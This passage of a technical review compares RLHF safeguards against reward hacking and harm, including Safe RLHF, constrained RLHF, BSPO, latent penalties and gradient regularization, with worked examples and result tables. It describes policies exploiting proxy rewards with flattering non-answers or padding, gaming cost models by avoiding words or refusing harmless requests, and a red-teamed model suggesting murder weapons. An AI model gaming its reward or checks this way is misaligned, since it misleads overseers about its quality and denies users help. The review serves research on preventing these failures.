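$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0.$$

A larger d makes the limit stricter. To enforce it, they trained the policy on R − λC, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the average is below it:

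$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C]+d\big).$$

In the second round of training, λ started at 0.5, α was 0.04 and d was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower. Suppose that the average cost is 2 at first, then 0, then −5:

| Update | Average cost | Amount above the limit | Multiplier before | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
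| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.553 | 0.590 |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | 0.590 | 0.563 |

In the first update, ln λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 5, or 0.1, which multiplies λ by 1.105. The percentage increase is smaller when λ is small, so if λ had started at 0.05, the same excess would have raised it by only 1%.

Dai and colleagues compared this moving weight with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with the starting model. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the moving one. Dai and colleagues also tried using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, which reduced harm much less than the combined cost model did.

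### The KL penalty inside Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues gave half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. They then divided the whole objective by 1 + λ to keep its scale steady. For a single answer, the result is

$$\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}\;-\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The coefficient β was 0.1 in all three rounds, so the KL penalty always had a weight of 0.05, while the weights on reward and cost added up to 1. Multiplying through by 1 + λ shows that the KL penalty grows relative to the reward whenever the multiplier λ does. A policy that breaks the safety limit therefore comes under more pressure both to be harmless and to stay near the reference model.

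A supervised loss also restrained the policy by continuing to train it on the examples that had taught the starting model to follow instructions, and PPO limited the size of each update. None of the comparisons with fixed weights or other cost signals tests whether the safety limit would have worked without the KL penalty.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its answers to the evaluation prompts harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, they judged 2.45% harmful. In pairwise comparisons, people also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80%. GPT-4's ratings showed a smaller gain in helpfulness (245 points) and a larger one in harmlessness (268 points).

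These are large improvements by human judgement, but several things changed between rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training data. In every round, crowdworkers labelled new answers, which were used to train new reward and cost models. The limit on the average cost dropped from 0 to −3 after the first round, and the weight of the supervised loss fell from 8 to 2 and then to 1. Each round also used the previous round's model as its reference, which in effect weakened the KL penalty.

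It is therefore unclear how much of the drop from 53% to 2% came from the constraint. Fresh comparisons alone had a large effect in the iterated experiments of Wolf and colleagues, which had no cost model. The first round provides cleaner evidence. Dai and colleagues relabelled the same answers from that round with a single overall preference and trained on those labels with ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This supports using separate labels and an explicit limit, at least when a KL penalty is present.

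The red-team attacks also exposed a failure that matters for deeper safety training. When a researcher asked the first-round model for the ideal murder weapon, it declined, then suggested weapons, then declined again. The third-round model declined throughout. Because the cost model scores complete answers, it can penalize harm that comes after a safe opening if the policy produces such answers during training.

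### Capping a reward where it stops being useful

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, applied constraints directly to reward hacking. They capped each proxy reward at its "proxy point", the value beyond which further increases lower true quality. This point has to be measured, unlike a harm limit, which is set by judging what is acceptable.

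Moskovitz and colleagues had GPT-2, a small and old language model, write the next line of everyday conversations. One proxy reward measured how much the wording overlapped with the line a person had written, and the other checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold reward was the average of six other measures of wording and variety. They chose these measures because the scores fell when either proxy was optimized too far, not because the scores matched human preferences.

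To find the caps, they trained policies with PPO on one proxy reward at a time, without a KL penalty. As the proxy rose, the gold reward climbed and then fell. The two proxies are correlated, so the best value for one depends on the other. They fitted the gold reward as a function of both proxies and set the caps at its highest point, 0.23 for wording and 0.48 for intent. Caps 10% higher or lower gave worse results, and so did caps set at each proxy's separate peak.

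Like early stopping, this procedure needs gold evaluations because the proxy reward doesn't show where the peak is. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that some access to the true measure is unavoidable. They also developed a version that searches for the caps during a single run, which saves computation but still requires a gold evaluation at each candidate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* later applied the method to a single learned reward model and found its cap in the same way, by comparing PPO runs without a KL penalty against a gold model.

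The best versions of the method kept the KL term instead of replacing it with the caps. Moskovitz and colleagues tried maximizing the rewards up to their caps, with a separate limit on divergence, but training was less stable and the results were worse. The two best versions made closeness to the initial model the main objective. One required each reward to reach at least its cap, and the other required it to equal the cap. The second did slightly better because its multipliers could turn negative and push a reward back down when it exceeded its cap. It also held up better than ordinary PPO when training lasted three times as long.

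With a single reward, this approach has the same ideal solution as an ordinary KL penalty. Among all policies with a given average reward, the one closest to the reference model is the best policy under a KL penalty for some value of beta, so the cap only selects beta. With several rewards, the cap also selects their relative weights, which is useful, but a KL penalty with some weighting of the rewards would still have produced the same policy. Moskovitz and colleagues make a related point about Ziegler and colleagues' adjustable beta, which behaves like a Lagrange multiplier for a limit on divergence.

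### Later changes to the harm constraint

In Safe RLHF, a noisy estimate of the average cost can make an unsafe policy look safe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin for this noise. During training, the limit applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The method then tests the finished policy on held-out prompts and returns no model if the upper confidence bound on the policy's average cost exceeds the limit.

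Suppose 4,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. At 90% confidence, the upper bound is −0.2 + 1.28 × 5/√4000, or about −0.1. This is below a limit of zero, so the policy passes. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Chittepu and colleagues' method never returned a policy that broke the limit. In single runs at each of five limits with a 3-billion-parameter model, their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

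The guarantee covers only sampling error in the average learned cost. It holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and Chittepu and colleagues note that adversarial users may not. They also trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the terms for safety labels. A learned cost of zero therefore no longer marks the border between safe and unsafe answers, and a policy can pass the test with high confidence without most of its answers being safe. The method keeps the KL penalty as part of the reward.

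Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, which applies only while the average cost is above the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\,0\big).$$

In this formula, d is the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. For rewards between 0 and 10 and an excess of at most 0.05, λ must be at least 200. The proof requires nonnegative rewards, and for rewards between −10 and 10 the required weight doubles. In practice, they used moderate weights because even a weight of 30 made the policy so cautious that its helpfulness dropped sharply. They also add a KL penalty to this objective, which the proof does not include.

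Their other change was a cost model that classifies each answer as safe or unsafe, trained on 2,500 labelled examples with no rankings. They argue that rankings can outweigh labels, because five answers yield ten comparisons but only five labels. In their example, a safe answer gets a cost of 0.1, which counts as unsafe. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published counts both answers' labels again in every comparison, so the same answer would get a cost of −0.45, which counts as safe.

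Pandit and colleagues' measurements are more worrying for Safe RLHF. Its cost model marked harmless answers as unsafe when they contained words such as "dangerous" or "unethical". XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The cost model gave the expected verdict on only 32 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers to these prompts, while human judges did so on 400. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 85% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own later test data, so a different scale or labelling standard may explain part of the gap.

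Pandit and colleagues also trained four policies to separate the effect of the cost model from that of the penalty. Human evaluators judged the answers:

| Cost model | Enforcement | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

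Changing the cost model alone helped more than changing the penalty alone, and changing both helped far more than the two separate gains added together. The prompts came from the team's own evaluation set, which probably favours a classifier the team built from its own labels. Dai and colleagues had found that a plain classifier gave the weaker cost signal, so label quality may matter more than the form of the loss.

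A third problem is that the policy and the multiplier can oscillate. The multiplier rises until the policy becomes too cautious, then falls until the policy becomes too permissive. Standard theory guarantees only that the average over all training steps converges, but developers deploy the last version of the policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) reduces the swings by extrapolating. It updates the multiplier using twice the current excess over the limit minus the previous excess, instead of the current excess alone. In the worked example, the second update would use 1 instead of 3, so the multiplier would rise more slowly before the policy reached the limit.

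Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the best one if training can adjust the probability of every answer freely, and to a policy near the best one for a neural network. The method keeps the KL penalty, and the proof depends on it because the penalty gives the objective a single best policy for each value of the multiplier. In their experiment, they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. They scored the policies with the same reward and cost models used in training, so the results are evidence of stable training but not of less reward hacking.

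### Harmless exploits and recognized harms

A harm constraint has no effect on an exploit that the cost model scores as harmless, such as the flattering non-answer in the running example. No value of the multiplier would reduce the exploit's lead, so developers who dropped the KL penalty would need another safeguard against it.

A constraint could still make room for deeper safety training with the penalty in place. Suppose that, in the same example, a cost model correctly scores the rare safe behaviour 10 points less harmful than its alternatives. The table shows the best policy's behaviour for two kinds of KL penalty. One keeps its weight at 5, and the other grows in proportion to 1 + λ, as in Safe RLHF:

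| Multiplier | Exploit, fixed KL weight | Safe behaviour, fixed KL weight | Exploit, growing KL weight | Safe behaviour, growing KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 21% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 94% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

With a fixed KL weight, the multiplier makes the safe behaviour common and leaves the exploit rare, because the policy diverges mainly where the cost model detects harm. If the KL weight grows, the stronger penalty cancels nearly all of the gain. Chittepu et al. and Pandit et al. use a fixed KL weight, so their objectives may suit deeper safety training better than the original, although neither team measured how its policies' divergence was distributed across prompts.

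The multiplier also amplifies the cost model's mistakes. If the model wrongly takes 10 points off an answer's cost for avoiding the word "dangerous", a multiplier of 4 turns that mistake into a 40-point advantage. The policy can then lower its measured cost by changing its vocabulary, or by refusing harmless requests, without becoming safer. A cost model is also no more reliable on unfamiliar text than a reward model. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the cost model's accuracy on safety labels was 95.6% in the first round and 84.5% in the second, after red-team prompts had entered the data. They then had new labels for retraining it, but a single long run without a KL penalty would have none.

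### Rare harm behind a good average

A limit on average cost allows safe answers to offset harmful ones. If 80% of a policy's answers have a cost of −5 and 20% have a cost of 5, the average is −3, which just meets the limit from Safe RLHF's later rounds. Only 2.45% of the final model's answers were harmful, but the limit did not require a rate that low. Lowering the cost of a refusal from −5 to −10 also reduces the average as much as replacing a harmful answer that has a cost of 2 with a safe one that has a cost of −3. The policy can therefore meet the limit partly by making safe refusals more emphatic.

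The offsetting matters most for rare and severe harms. Suppose a policy gives dangerous instructions with a cost of 20 on one prompt in a thousand and answers with a cost of −5 on all the others. Its average cost is −4.975, so the multiplier keeps falling. Chittepu and colleagues' confidence test wouldn't help, because the average really is well below the limit. A classifier with scores between 0 and 1, like the one Pandit and colleagues use, limits how much very safe answers can offset harmful ones. But it also caps the cost of the worst possible answer at 1, hardly more than the cost of a mildly harmful one.

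Developers could instead set a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each kind of dangerous request, and Li and colleagues' formulation allows several constraints at once. A rare failure could then raise its own multiplier even if the overall average looked good. Developers would have to think of each kind in advance and have enough training prompts of that kind to estimate its average cost. They would also need prompts that contain the beginning of a harmful answer, because responses sampled from scratch seldom test whether a model can recover from one.

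## The safeguards compared in one experiment

The safeguards are hard to rank across separate experiments because each experiment used different models, data and gold rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* compares several of them on the same policy. Its own method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), did best. Gold reward kept rising under BSPO, even at KL divergences where runs with a KL penalty had begun to overoptimize. But BSPO still constrains the policy to a distribution, so its success doesn't show that such a constraint is unnecessary.

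### The shared set-up

The policy started as Alpaca-7B. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained on 57,000 comparisons from the public UltraFeedback dataset, relabelled 30,000 comparisons. The BSPO team used those labels to train proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had four reward models that differed only in their random seed. For constrained PPO, which holds the proxy reward at a cap, the team searched for the cap several times and used the most conservative result.

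| Method | Extra settings to choose | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | None | Close to the maximum |
| PPO with a KL penalty | Penalty weight | Short |
| Ensemble, variance-weighted | Variance weight | Close to the maximum |
| Ensemble, worst case | None | Short |
| Constrained PPO | Cap on the proxy reward | Unpredictable |
| BSPO | Probability threshold and minimum value | In between |

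With all three proxies, BSPO reached the highest gold reward and showed no overoptimization, while most of the other methods overoptimized. Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward near its cap, but the gold reward kept changing. Reversing 15% of the proxy's training labels lowered every method's gold reward, but BSPO stayed ahead. The team published these results as curves, without final gold rewards or divergences, so they are better evidence for how the methods rank than for how many nats BSPO adds to the divergence budget.

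A second test did produce numbers. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o compare checkpoints in place of people. The starting model had an Elo rating of 1178:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 1182 | 1164 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 1202 | 1195 |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 |

BSPO's final policy beat the starting model 61.5% of the time and the ensemble's final policy 56.8% of the time. The evidence that PPO overoptimized here is weak, because its earlier checkpoint beat its later one only 52.6% of the time. It would take about 1,500 comparisons to put that rate two standard errors from an even split. This test also left out the KL penalty.

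### Which comparisons depend on tuning

The worst-case ensemble gives the cleanest comparison because it has no weight to tune. However, neither ensemble's formula includes a KL penalty, and Coste and colleagues had found that such ensembles prevent overoptimization only when combined with a small one. In this experiment, ensembles therefore fail as a replacement for the KL penalty, but the experiment does not test them alongside one.

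The KL penalty's result in the main comparison depends on its weight, which the team does not list. A separate comparison is more convincing because it tests several weights. Runs with a KL penalty overoptimized at smaller divergences than BSPO reached without overoptimizing, so BSPO's advantage did not come only from one badly chosen weight.

It is less clear whether BSPO can do without a KL penalty. The published algorithm subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, but the list of settings omits the penalty's weight. The team says that the two methods are compatible and that it kept the comparison with the KL penalty fair. BSPO may have needed only a tiny penalty, or none, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

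The gold model helped set the cap for constrained PPO, so a lack of information does not explain the method's poor result. But the experiment used only one reward, so constrained PPO could not benefit from its main advantage, which is balancing several rewards.

All the methods used the same kind of reward model, which was also trained to predict the text of the preference data. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* reports that adding text-generation losses like this one by itself reduces overoptimization. The baselines had this benefit too, so it can't explain BSPO's lead.

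BSPO worked well with thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001, but improvement was slower at 0.0000001 and 0.001. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (2026) later compared BSPO with the KL penalty and tuned both. For its smaller models, it tried six KL weights from 0 to 0.2 and three BSPO thresholds, and kept the best of each for every dataset.

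### How BSPO identifies unfamiliar answers

An ordinary reward model replaces a language model's next-token output with a single score. BSPO's reward model produces a score but also keeps the next-token output, which estimates q(a | s), the probability that token a follows the text s in the preference data. A token is supported if this probability exceeds a threshold, 0.0001 in the main runs. An answer is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token.

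The team checked this rule on answers from three PPO runs, pairing each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. For supported answers, the proxy's ranking matched the gold model's on 72% to 76% of pairs, about as often as on its test set. For unsupported answers, it matched on only 58% to 62%. Unsupported tokens became much more common as overoptimization set in during ordinary training, but stayed rare under BSPO.

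The rule identifies answers on which the proxy is unreliable, but the proxy still misjudged about a quarter of the supported pairs, and BSPO has no defence against those errors. The team proves that, in the ideal case, the method improves steadily until it reaches the supported policy with the highest proxy reward. That policy would exploit any error the proxy makes on familiar text.

### How BSPO lowers their value

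PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. If a token leads to text with a higher predicted reward than before, PPO makes that token more likely. BSPO changes what the critic learns:

$$\text{target for } V(s_{t+1})=\begin{cases}\text{the usual target}, & q(a_t\mid s_t)>\epsilon,\\ V_{\min}, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the text so far, a<sub>t</sub> is the next token, s<sub>t+1</sub> is the text with that token added, and ε is the threshold. V<sub>min</sub> was −15, lower than any reward.

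Suppose the critic values an unfinished answer at 2. A supported token raises the value to 3, so it counts as one point better than expected. An unsupported token leads to an answer that the reward model would wrongly score at 7, but the critic has learned to value the text after that token at −15. The token therefore counts as 17 points worse than expected, and the policy learns to avoid it.

The team says this lowers unsupported values without affecting supported ones, which is exactly true only once the policy has stopped choosing unsupported tokens. If the policy in this example still chose the unsupported token 10% of the time, the text before it would be worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 15, or 1.2, instead of 3. Supported text therefore loses some value early in training, when it often leads to unsupported text.

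A KL penalty applies even when the model only shifts probability among familiar answers. Suppose the reference model gives a clear answer 10% of the time and a muddled one 90% of the time, and both are common in the preference data. Reversing those shares produces a KL divergence of 1.76 nats, which reduces the reward by 0.35 points at a KL weight of 0.2. BSPO does not penalize this change, which is the strongest argument for using it to allow more divergence from the reference model.

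That freedom also applies to exploits made of familiar tokens. For example, BSPO would probably allow the lists that spread in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, because lists were common enough in the preference data for their first token to be far above BSPO's threshold. An answer can also be unfamiliar as a whole even if each of its tokens is supported. BSPO counts an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, as supported, although the data would almost never contain it. If the reference model gave the tokens the same probabilities, a policy that always wrote that answer would have a KL divergence of 691 nats from the reference model.

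### A penalty on unusual representations

Miao and colleagues measure distance in their reward model's compressed representation of each answer, a list of 128 or 256 numbers. They use outliers there as a stopping signal, and they also turned the distance into a penalty:

$$r(x,y)-\gamma\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

h is the answer's representation, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the initial policy's representations, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations. If the initial policy's answers have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a move of 2 units is a distance of 1 in the first direction and 20 in the second. At the team's preferred γ of 0.1, the deductions for these moves are 0.1 and 2 points, respectively.

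This penalty replaced the KL penalty. The team tested both with the same compressed reward model on four language models, and GPT-4 compared the resulting policies. The table gives the share of prompts on which the policy with the latent penalty won and lost:

| Language model | Helpfulness prompts: won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: won / lost | PKU-SafeRLHF: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% | 31.5% / 27.3% |
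| Mistral, 7B | 50.7% / 15.9% | 33.3% / 27.2% | 36.7% / 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 51.2% / 17.0% | 31.6% / 27.5% | 34.0% / 21.7% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 62.4% / 16.8% | 32.0% / 26.0% | 31.7% / 24.8% |

The latent penalty beat the KL penalty by 34 to 46 points on helpfulness prompts but by only 4 to 12 on the two sets of safety prompts. One of those sets, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains dangerous prompts from outside the training data. Poor tuning of the KL penalty probably doesn't explain the lead, since the team tried eight weights from 0.0001 to 1. But the same weight had to apply to both helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Hacking was worse on the harmlessness prompts, and a weight strong enough to control it there may have held back helpfulness more than necessary.

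Some form of anchoring still mattered for safety. Adding the latent penalty to the compressed reward model improved answers to harmlessness prompts for all four language models. With Qwen2.5, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty beat the compressed one without any penalty on 37.8% of these prompts and lost on 29.7%. A better reward model therefore did not always compensate for having no penalty.

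These results weren't checked against a gold reward, and GPT-4 was asked which answer most people would prefer, even on dangerous prompts. Win rates also don't measure how far a policy moved. Miao and colleagues argue that the latent penalty leaves more room for exploration, which is consistent with the gains in helpfulness, but a more helpful policy need not have a larger KL divergence.

### A different distance is still an anchor

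The latent penalty replaces the KL penalty but keeps the initial policy as the anchor. BSPO uses the preference data as its anchor, possibly alongside the usual KL penalty. Both change which movements of the policy count as large. Even plain reinforcement learning has some anchoring, because training on the policy's own samples favours solutions with a small KL divergence, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes.

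A different measure of distance is not necessarily more permissive than KL. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm and then subtracts one. This penalizes rare answers much more heavily than KL does.

In the running example, training raises the flattering non-answer from 1% to 60% and the safe behaviour from 0.1% to 75%. For the latent distance, suppose that these starting shares hold across all the initial policy's answers and that each behaviour differs from ordinary answers in its own direction. A behaviour with share p is then √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the mean. For BSPO, suppose that each behaviour's first token is as probable in the preference data as the behaviour is under the reference model, and that the later tokens are common.

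| Measure | Exploit | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.1 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 35 | 562 |
| Latent distance | 9.9 | 31.6 |
| BSPO | No charge | No charge |

The first three measures all place the safe behaviour farther away than the exploit. Without a KL penalty, the latent penalty would need a γ of about 0.51 to cancel the exploit's 5-point lead. At that strength, it would deduct about 16 points from the safe behaviour, twice its 8-point lead. BSPO would fully allow the safe behaviour, but it would also allow the exploit.

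### Safe behaviour that is rare in the data

BSPO would allow a new safe behaviour only if its probability is above the threshold. Suppose a model has begun to give dangerous instructions and should break off. The first token of the refusal must have a probability above 0.0001 in the preference data, given the harmful text before it. If people compared only answers that refused at once or complied throughout, the probability could easily be lower. BSPO would then value the refusal at −15, however highly the reward model scored it. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 would discourage the refusal much less, subtracting only about 0.12 points for a token that the reference model gives once in 100,000 times.

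The threshold is low enough that a modest number of examples might be enough. Developers could expand the preference data with answers that recover from harmful openings, which would make the recovery supported and also teach the reward model how to score it. If the data contained no examples of the exploit, BSPO could then separate the recovery from the exploit. A KL penalty can't do this because it doesn't use the labels.

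The latent penalty might permit the recovery without new examples if the reward model represents the recovery much like an ordinary refusal. But an answer that starts harmfully and ends safely might resemble neither a refusal nor a normal answer. Miao and colleagues show that their penalty, much like AdvPO's, amounts to caution about uncertain rewards. Their proof assumes that the preference data come from the initial policy, but the comparisons in their experiments came from Anthropic's public datasets. An answer could therefore be well covered by the preference labels and still be far from anything the initial policy wrote.

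Developers would have to change the initial policy to bring such an answer closer. They could train it on examples of recovery before reinforcement learning begins and measure distance from the resulting model. In the simplified example, raising the safe behaviour's share from 0.1% to 5% would cut its latent distance from 31.6 to 4.4. The same training would also reduce an ordinary KL penalty on the behaviour.

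## Replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization

Gradient regularization discourages policies whose reward would change a lot if their weights changed slightly. Unlike BSPO and the latent penalty, which both keep the policy near some distribution, it doesn't measure distance from a distribution. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared gradient regularization without a KL penalty to a tuned KL penalty. Gradient regularization usually did better, but the models were small and the team did not report how far the regularized policies moved from the reference model.

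### Sharp peaks in the proxy reward

A good answer usually stays good if its wording changes slightly, whereas an exploit may depend on a precise detail. A judging model might give a wrong answer full marks only when it has a certain format, for example. Ackermann and colleagues therefore expect many exploits to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. They steer training towards broader peaks by maximizing

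$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_{\phi}J(\phi)\rVert^{2}.$$

Here φ is the policy's weights, J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the penalty's strength. The gradient is the list of rates at which J changes with each weight, and its squared norm is the sum of the squares of those rates.

The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, so the penalty is zero there whether the peak is sharp or broad. The penalty acts while the policy is climbing and whenever noisy updates push the policy off the top. If one peak curves ten times as sharply as another, the same small displacement from the top produces ten times the gradient and a hundred times the penalty.

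The gradient penalty does not depend on how rare a behaviour was under the reference model, so in the running example, raising the safe behaviour from 0.1% to 75% would incur no extra penalty for its rarity. But the gradient penalty would not necessarily stop the flattering non-answer either, because a policy that always gives the non-answer also has a gradient of zero and receives the 5 extra points of reward. Gradient regularization helps only if the exploit depends on details that small changes in the weights would disrupt.

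### Computing the penalty

Training on this penalty directly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a language model. Ackermann and colleagues approximate them with two ordinary gradients of the training loss, which is low when the reward is high. They compute the gradient g₁ at the current weights, move the weights by a small step εg₁ in the direction that lowers the reward, and compute a second gradient g₂ there. They then restore the original weights and update them with

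$$g=g_1+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2-g_1).$$

The two gradients are nearly equal where the reward changes at a steady rate, so the correction disappears there, but they differ a lot where the reward curves sharply. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g = g₂ and each update uses the gradient computed at slightly worse weights. This is close to sharpness-aware minimization, an older method for finding flat solutions in supervised learning.

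The second gradient adds little to training time. On the team's hardware, it increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers for that update took 7.4 seconds.

The method also takes a shortcut by computing both gradients from the same sampled answers, although the exact calculation needs fresh answers from the displaced weights. In single runs on Reddit summaries, the shortcut reached a win rate of 58.4% at its best strength, and the version with fresh answers reached 53.0%. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra noise from resampling. Still, the version closer to the theory did worse, which gives some reason to doubt that the theory explains the gains.

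### What the proof assumes

The theoretical argument first links flat peaks in the weights to flat peaks in the answers. At a flat peak, two similar answers from the policy seldom receive very different proxy rewards. The argument then shows that such pairs, where they do occur, reveal errors in the proxy. If the true rewards of two similar answers can differ by at most a, and the proxy separates a fraction P of the policy's answer pairs by more than K although they are that similar, then

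$$\text{excess loss}\;\ge\;2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(a)\big)^2\,P .$$

The excess loss is how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. With a = 0.2, K = 3 and P = 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.03. For comparison, guessing every preference at 50% gives a total loss of 0.69.

The first step assumes that answers are points in a continuous space, that the policy's answers follow a bell curve around an average, and that the proxy reward is smooth. But a language model picks discrete tokens. The second step assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. That is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit spoils a solution, and for safety, where adding the word "not" can turn a dangerous instruction into a warning. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring similarity by meaning, but the proof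 does not include such a measure.

The inequality also shows only that sharp differences imply errors. A flat region can still be wrong, and the team acknowledges that gradient regularization could even favour such a region. The long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found are a plausible example, because reward models that overrate length can raise the score gradually with each added sentence.

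### Win rates on AlpacaFarm

The main test trained Qwen2.5 policies on instructions from AlpacaFarm. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the better answer in each pair used to train the reward models. It later compared the policies' answers with reference answers from the dataset, so it served as the gold reward. Every run used early stopping, based on the win rate during training:

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
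|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularizer | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

In the runs without a regularizer, early stopping alone gained nothing for the smallest model and 1.1 points for the middle one. It gained 17.9 points for the largest, about two thirds of the gain with a KL penalty. Early stopping did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where it nearly matched the KL penalty. One possible reason is that their PPO runs limited the size of each update, whereas these runs made one update per batch, in which case that limit has no effect.

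Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty at every model size. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times, with new starting policies and reward models, and gradient regularization had small but consistent leads of 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. The 6.4-point lead at 3 billion parameters comes from a single run of the pipeline, in which they tried only two KL weights. When the reward model was most accurate, reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularization.

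The KL baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. The team added the penalty to the training loss, using a standard library's estimate of the divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a much larger one by minimizing KL divergence, and the model made little progress with one common low-noise estimate. The choice of estimate mattered little when the policy stayed close to the reference model. If the library's estimate has the same weakness, the penalty would have had the least effect on the policies that had moved farthest from the reference model.

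The gold reward rose without a KL penalty, which meets the first requirement for a substitute, but the divergence budget is still unknown. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gradient-regularized runs stopped sooner than the KL runs, in one case after 8.5 minutes instead of 41, so they may not have moved far from the starting model. Responses were limited to 106 tokens, which left little room for padding, the most familiar gradual exploit.

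There appear to be no independent replications yet. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) applies a related idea to reasoning, but its analysis keeps a KL term, so it doesn't test whether the penalty can be dropped.

### Moving the reference model during training

Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. On Reddit summaries, where a large reward model supplied the gold reward, Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with an ordinary KL penalty:

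| Policy | Fixed reference model | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In the ideal case, resetting the reference model is equivalent to using a smaller beta, so the team compared a beta of 0.3 with resets every 200 steps to a beta of 0.06 with a fixed reference model. After five resets, the proxy rewards were similar, as expected, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Gradually lowering beta while keeping the original reference model also helped, but less than resets did.

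Their explanation is that long rounds regularize the gradient indirectly. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error on the policy's answers all fell. Each new round then began where the reward model was more accurate.

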